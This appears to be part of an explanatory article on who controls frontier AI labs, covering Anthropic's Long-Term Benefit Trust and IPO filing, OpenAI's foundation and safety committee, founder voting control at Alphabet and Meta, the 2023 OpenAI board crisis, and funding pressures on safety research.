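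The trust has five seats, and its members choose their own successors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The other four members are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have, but none of the four came from AI safety research. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

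The trustees also cannot move chips to the safety team. Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the S-1 denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. They can influence the research budget only by giving advice and by choosing directors who care about research.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, though one of those seats needs an additional approval, and the founders' share decides the other three. If the two sides disagreed, the trust's directors could outvote the founders' and replace Amodei as chief executive, but only if the trust had filled its seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) pointed out that one of the four seats was vacant in early October and that the charter at the time let the chief executive break ties. A three-to-three split would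 have gone Amodei's way.

People have argued since 2023 about whether anyone can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presented it as an independent body that would eventually choose most of the board, but a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required majority would grow over time, and they called the trust "a kind of modest experiment".

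The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, withdrew part of the criticism. Some stockholders can go to court to enforce the trust's rules, and this had looked like a loophole. The critic had since heard that it is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks those rules. In October, loops read the charter and found no provision for overriding the trust, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

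By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Insiders would then have much of the power that worried the early critics, and outside investors would have little. Insiders also have some influence over appointments. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because the trust controls the board, and that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The committee gets advance notice of new trustees but cannot veto them.

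Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace the whole board at one meeting. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

Readers of the filing disagreed about whether this is reassuring. Popular AI said the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but also concentrates authority in a small group. Mowshowitz was less impressed because he found that Anthropic was playing down what it would give up for safety. Both can be right, because the filing makes it hard for shareholders to complain later that the company put its mission first, but doesn't commit the company to any particular sacrifice for that mission.

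### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and the right to appoint and remove all its directors. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, and accept several conditions they set.

OpenAI's strictest governance rule is that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security matters. Anthropic's directors have to weigh shareholders' returns in such decisions. The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee can also order the company to reduce a risk, and can block the release of a model. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board and attends the company's board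 meetings only as an observer.

These powers are better suited to decisions about releases than budgets. A committee can block a model that fails a test, but it is unclear whether the size of a ten-year research programme counts as a "safety and security" matter. If it doesn't, the usual balancing applies, and the directors can give the programme as little as they like.

The foundation also has little separation from the company it controls. At the time of the reorganisation, nearly all of its directors, including Altman, sat on both boards. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, counting Kolter, who weren't on the company's board. However, the attorneys general can go to court if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose. Anthropic isn't controlled by a charity, so its mission lacks an outside enforcer of that kind.

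The arrangement survived a legal challenge on 18 May 2026, when a federal jury ruled against Musk in his lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins (Fortune, 2026).

### Founders in control

Alphabet and Meta have no trust or foundation above them, but their founders can outvote everyone else. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes with about 13% of its shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half of Alphabet's votes.

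Both companies have funded slow projects. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and kept funding it despite heavy losses, including £477 million in 2019. One result was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. Meta's virtual reality division lost more than $70 billion between 2021 and 2025. It is hard to attribute all this spending to the founders' voting control, since both companies had enormous advertising profits. The founders also chose which projects to protect, and Meta cut jobs at its basic-research lab even though Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes.

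Investors have grown used to such arrangements. According to figures Lichtenberg took from finance professor Jay Ritter, 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. That doesn't prove that founder control helps, because founders can demand it most easily when investors are very eager to buy.

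The advantage also seems to fade. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with unequal votes start out with higher valuations than similar companies but lose this premium roughly six to nine years after listing. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found in 2010 that such companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the profits, and less when they had more of the votes. Anthropic's founders have a majority of the votes and a small claim on the profits, which was the less valuable combination in that study.

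The evidence is mixed on whether protecting companies from shareholders helps innovation. Thomas Chemmanur and Xuan Tian studied very close shareholder votes on whether to keep takeover defences, where chance largely decided the outcome. Companies that kept their defences went on to produce more and better patents, and the effect was stronger in more competitive industries. By contrast, Julian Atanassov found that after American states passed laws making hostile takeovers harder, companies in those states produced fewer and less influential patents. Protected managers can use their freedom to take risks or to avoid hard work, and changing voting rights does not determine which they do.

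### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's board was about as protected from investors as a board can be. A nonprofit controlled the business, investors had no vote on its directors, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board.

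By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave. They had a financial reason to want Altman back, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt. Many also trusted Altman more than the directors, who had barely explained why they removed him. Altman had his job back by late Tuesday, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

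The directors could legally have refused, but they would then have controlled a company with almost no staff, while Microsoft had the people and broad rights to use OpenAI's existing technology. The same research would have continued at Microsoft, which no nonprofit controls.

A law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. According to Fortune, former directors testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them. But a board that can't remove an executive it distrusts would also have trouble overruling him about chips. Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

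Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and colleagues describe a wider problem they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk". According to Fortune, they argue that people appointed to guard a company's mission may hurt its investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in protest, and Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the settlements. Fried thinks OpenAI's reorganisation does not solve the underlying problem.

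OpenAI's chief executive and staff beat the directors by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's rules would let its founders and staff beat the trust with a vote. A defender could reply that this lets the company correct a bad decision by the trustees without destroying itself. But it also makes the trust weakest against people who own a lot of shares and work on the models. Many of those people may care more about safety than the trustees do, and they can quit in protest if the founders neglect it, but the trust was supposed to work without relying on them.

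### Raising money, and giving it away

Voting control does not reduce a lab's need for money. Zinner put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares to the public and to its suppliers. That money and the $146.6 billion it already had in cash, investments and credit would cover less than a third of the commitments, so the rest has to come from customers or new investors.

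A low share price would hurt Anthropic even though shareholders can't remove its leaders. To raise $50 billion at $100 a share, a company has to sell 500 million shares. If a big commitment to slow research cut the price to $80, the company would have to sell 625 million, and existing shareholders, including staff, would own a smaller part of it.

The founders' votes remove the threat of a takeover, but in Stein's model a company that is about to sell shares still has a reason to neglect long-term work that investors can't see. Anthropic's November share sales came to about 8% of the company. Under the earlier example's assumptions, sales of that size would raise the return managers demand from 10% to about 39%. Founders who are about to give shares to charity could add to the pressure, since they have a reason to care about this year's share price.

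Suppliers also have influence through contracts. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as AMD's chips reached delivery and deployment milestones, and half of that commitment remains. Zinner found no sign that suppliers had used such terms to pressure Anthropic, but the terms reward Anthropic for installing chips quickly.

Governance rules protect a lab even less from its rivals, because a trust that can choose the directors still can't keep customers from moving to a better model.

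Charitable owners could also help by paying for research whose benefits go to others. Anthropic put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The OpenAI Foundation held a stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI reorganised, and it announced plans then to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. If the Anthropic fund spent 1% of its value each year on safety research outside the company, that would be $700 million, more than the roughly $540 million a year that Anthropic's own safety computing may have cost in early 2026. Neither Anthropic nor its rivals would need to profit from the results. But both charities hold most of their wealth in shares of a single lab, so they can afford more safety research when that lab is ahead of its rivals.
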